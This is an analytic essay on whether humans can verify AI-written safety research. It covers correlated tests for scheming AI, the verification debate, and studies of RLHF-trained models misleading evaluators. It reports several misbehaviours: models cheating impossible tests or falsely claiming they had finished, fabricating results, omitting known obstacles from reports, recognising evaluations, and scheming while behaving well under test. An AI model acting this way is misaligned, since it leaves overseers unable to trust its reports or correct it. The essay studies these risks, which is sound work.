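They distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from *fuzzy* ones, which do not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even if people cannot say how they know. The troublesome ones are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because people tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks.

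Safety assessments depend on many such tasks. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does, so researchers instead test its honesty, look for signals inside its network, or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results mean for the real system. Even work that looks well defined involves judgment. For example, an agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous log.

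Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for such decisions but ultimately makes them by overall impression, usually with good results. Thezvi tentatively accepted that the risk of misalignment was low, but rejected the decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, citing an outside estimate that AI was already making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster.

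Scientists have often misjudged evidence and later corrected themselves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a mistake may not be exposed until the AI is deployed. Developers learn something from each agent they deploy, so they get more feedback than this argument might suggest, but a scheming agent waiting for a better opportunity would behave well in the meantime.

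### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes, but agents' mistakes may be harder to find, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors that reviewers would notice and 100 that they would not. If training removes 95 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, the agent makes 105 errors instead of 200, but reviewers catch fewer than one in 20 of its errors, down from half.

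Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think of. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for sceming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the AI under test can read. Reviewers could easily correct this if they thought to look. Later agents might rely on concepts that people can't understand. Agents also produce research quickly, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, the flaw carries over into all later work that tries to improve scores on that measure.

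Current models misreport their work. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues have no comparable figures for errors that reviewers fail to notice, so they support this part of their case with argument rather than data.

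### Five findings that agree

Even if every finding is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming. Together they make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

A simpler case shows the size of the mistake. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI systems, 2,000 are schemers, and every system takes five tests for scheming. Non-schemers always pass, and a schemer passes any given test 30% of the time. If a schemer's results on different tests are independent, only about 5 schemers pass all five, along with the 8,000 other systems, so a system that passes all five has about a 1 in 1,650 chance of being a schemer.

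Now suppose that 400 of the schemers can recognise a test and always behave well during one. The remaining 1,600 pass each test 12.5% of the time. Schemers as a group still pass any single test 30% of the time, so each finding is as accurate as before.

| Tests passed | Schemers remaining if results are independent | Schemers remaining if 400 recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 180 | 425 |
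| 3 | 54 | 403 |
| 5 | 5 | 400 |

A system that passes all five tests now has a 1 in 21 chance of being a schemer, nearly 80 times the earlier figure. A hundred more tests of the same kind would not reduce that chance. A single test that worked equally well on systems that recognise it would reduce the 400 to 120. Studying one test at a time would not reveal the problem, because the columns show the same figures after the first test.

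The assumption is plausible. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had.

In this example, a single ability causes the whole problem, and researchers could look for it. Other connections are harder to find. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Errors in any two of the papers are then independent, so comparing the papers in pairs would not reveal the connection. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

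Papers by AI agents could have many such connections. The agents may share weights and training data, their reviewers share human biases, and everyone may use the same methods. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies already draw networks showing how their pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think such networks could help, though people can only draw the connections they know about.

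An assessment based on a few decisive papers would be easier to put together, but if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. There is some evidence against trusting it. In the part of Anthropic's assessment that thezvi quotes, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work through research scenarios, and the model judged poorly which technical details mattered. It also cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The scenarios were not about AI safety, but choosing the decisive papers for a safety assessment requires the same kind of judgment.

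### Whether checking is easier than doing

Research written by AI agents would be less worrying if checking research were much easier than doing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is. Someone who would never find a bug in a large program can usually confirm it once an AI critic points out the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. People also choose between smartphones that they could not build. Instagram took engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

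Leike accepts that cryptography provides exceptions, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he thinks alignment research follows the general rule. Otherwise, he says, researchers could hardly convince each other of anything, and everyone would have to come up with each good idea independently.

He proposes building up evaluation in levels. People would train a first assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, and train a second assistant on those. He also warns that an AI may be better than its overseers at recognising which tasks are too hard for them to judge, and could learn to do as it likes on those tasks.

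In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that verification is easier than generation. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth says that P ≠ NP supports the intuition that verification is easier only because NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

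Christiano replied that anyone who receives a program they can't judge can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It would be very hard to verify that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. He thinks everyday experience is a better guide than the halting example, since reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit.

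Wentworth objected that reviewing is easy because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He argued that if missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would agree to review a paper. Christiano answered that nobody would write a paper either if an error in it carried the same penalty. He thinks delegation can work as long as cheating has a meaningful chance of being caught. That chance may deter an agent that can be punished, but it is not enough for a system that could take over the first time its cheating goes undetected.

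Their disagreement then narrowed to whether people can recognise a fault once someone points it out. Wentworth suggested looking for counterexamples in contests for deliberately obscure C code. He also argued that the unreliability of juries suggests ordinary people often cannot follow one lawyer's correct criticism of another. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly after an explanation. In software, the critic can also demonstrate the fault by carrying out the attack.

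The evidence from juries is weak because, as another reader noted, courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them. Christiano's evidence is better, but it concerns faults that a critic has already found. A safety assessment has to support the claim that no other faults remain, and a list of confirmed bugs doesn't show that. His evidence also concerns code, where an attack either works or doesn't. A critic who says that an honesty test measures the wrong thing can't demonstrate this in a comparable way.

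### Faulty goods

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* compares delegating alignment research to AI with buying household goods. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the carpet to the refrigerator, he would find a fault that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects similar results from delegating alignment research, though he doesn't rule out that it could work.

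Wentworth's best-known case comes from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, which describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it, undoing part of the cooling. Buyers feel the cold air coming out of the machine but do not notice the leak. One commenter later estimated that the single-hose design was 20–30% less efficient than a two-hose design, a substantial loss but smaller than the post had implied.

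Several readers replied that a bad refrigerator does not refute the claim that checking is *easier* than doing. To refute it, Wentworth would have to show that people could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to notice the flaws in the one they bought, and most people could not. The readers are right, and their point justifies delegation for most purposes.

Wentworth argued that being easier to check than to do is not enough to make a safety assessment safe to delegate. The assessment may still be too hard to check well enough. An unnoticed fault in a refrigerator wastes some electricity, but if people can't check a property that is necessary for survival, they can't safely delegate the work, however easy the other properties are to check.

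### Problems that are not computational

Wentworth also claimed that most real-world problems are outside NP. For example, he says he cannot write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He argues that even a perfect simulation of him would not give him such a formula, because neither his statements nor his choices match those values.

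Another reader thought this confused two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is an exact mathematical question. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method, which is to try every assignment. For refrigerators, nobody can describe even a slow method. If Wentworth could write down an efficient function that scored each refrigerator by his values, the problem would be in P, because he could score every model in the shop and buy the best. He lacks a criterion, and more computing power would not supply one.

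This reply undermines arguments from complexity on both sides. P ≠ NP cannot support Leike's view that people can check safety research, and the halting problem cannot support Wentworth's view that they can't, unless someone first states exactly what the research has to establish. People can do this for parts of an assessment, such as a proof about a piece of software or the claim that no input below a certain size makes a network produce a forbidden output. The results about NP and coNP apply to those parts, but not to the judgment that an honesty test is evidence of how an AI will behave once it has real power. How well people make judgments of that kind has to be tested by experiment.

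### How well people check AI's work

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of small models that are now long out of date. The study examined *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. During training, an automatic score that imitates human ratings usually replaces the people.

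The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions were given a question about a long passage and two possible answers. They had three minutes to decide which was correct, with the help of the model's answer and argument. This task had two versions, with different automatic scores. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared answers from before and after the training, without telling anyone which were which.

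| Task | Rise in people's approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, score made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but it made them better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. People checked the programs written after training at least as carefully as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

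The programming result resembles the case of valve rules selected with a fixed set of tests. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass every test the evaluators wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. The programs were also harder to read, which made people rely on tests even more.

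Nobody had asked the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues trained models to give correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often. A method that detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on the models from this study, so methods that catch planned deception may not catch deception that training produces by accident. The short time limits probably made the evaluators less accurate, and the researchers did not test how much the evaluators would have improved with more time or expertise.

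In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. An assertion is a line of code that specifies a condition a function's result must satisfy. Some researchers hope that programmers can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code. One function in the study was meant to list the elements that two lists share, without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1, but the faulty assertion required two 1s.

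The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. If half of all assertions are correct, an accepted one has only about a 59% chance of being correct. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised confidence compared with none. The assertions came from old models, but the programmers had trouble reading them, and assertions from newer models will not necessarily be easier to read.

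Warning people that an AI makes mistakes does not reliably help them find those mistakes either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals AI-written analyses of marketing data, repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find some. The professionals frequently missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to see. Presenting the analysis in separate steps, with alternatives for each decision, helped only partly.

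Scientists who use AI in their work seldom check its output thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected researchers' accounts of using AI-written code. More than half (52.8%) mentioned running the code to check it, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. The researchers' confidence was not reliably related to how they had checked the code. Running code is a poor test of a statistical analysis, because a wrong analysis can run without errors and produce a plausible number.

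### Critics and planted errors

Reviewers judge papers better when they can see how the work was done. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared papers written by three AI agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code. Each agent's average score fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points when reviewers considered the code and experimental records as well as the paper. Claude Code had occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed. Many papers had too little evidence, such as one small dataset where readers would expect several. This fault affected 82.1% of Kimi Code's papers, 41.0% of Codex's and 25.6% of Claude Code's.

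People cannot read such records for thousands of papers, so they will need AI critics. To measure whether critics help, Leike recommends a method he credits to William Saunders. Researchers put a subtle flaw in a real answer, then show either the original or the flawed version to judges, only some of whom have an AI assistant. Since the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often each group finds it. In an early trial with text summaries, people found more flaws when they had AI-written critiques. One weakness, raised by a member of Leike's audience, is that an assistant might notice the alteration without understanding what is wrong with the answer.

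Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors on a larger scale, putting 100 into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Different systems therefore missed different errors, which is encouraging for the use of several critics. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and a critic that objected to every sentence would also have found most of the errors.

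All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A critic can't compare a missing statement with the rest of the paper, as it could a false one. Agents may also be leaving more out of their reports. According to thezvi, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. More critics who read only the report would probably not solve this, but a critic with the full record of the work could look for the obstacles there.

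People can also plant only the errors they think of, so a high score is weak evidence about mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results came out after the end of an AI's training data. Researchers could ask agents to continue a project from its early notes, then compare the agents' conclusions with the actual results. The agents would make their own mistakes, and the researchers would know the right answer.

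Training agents on questions with known answers might also make them better at questions without known answers, but nobody can check this directly. An agent that has learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests may be no better at designing a test that measures honesty. If the existing tests are flawed, it will have learned to predict flawed results. Splitting an assessment into smaller questions, as debate does, makes some judgments easier, but people would still have to decide how much each experiment matters and then combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that does this satisfactorily.
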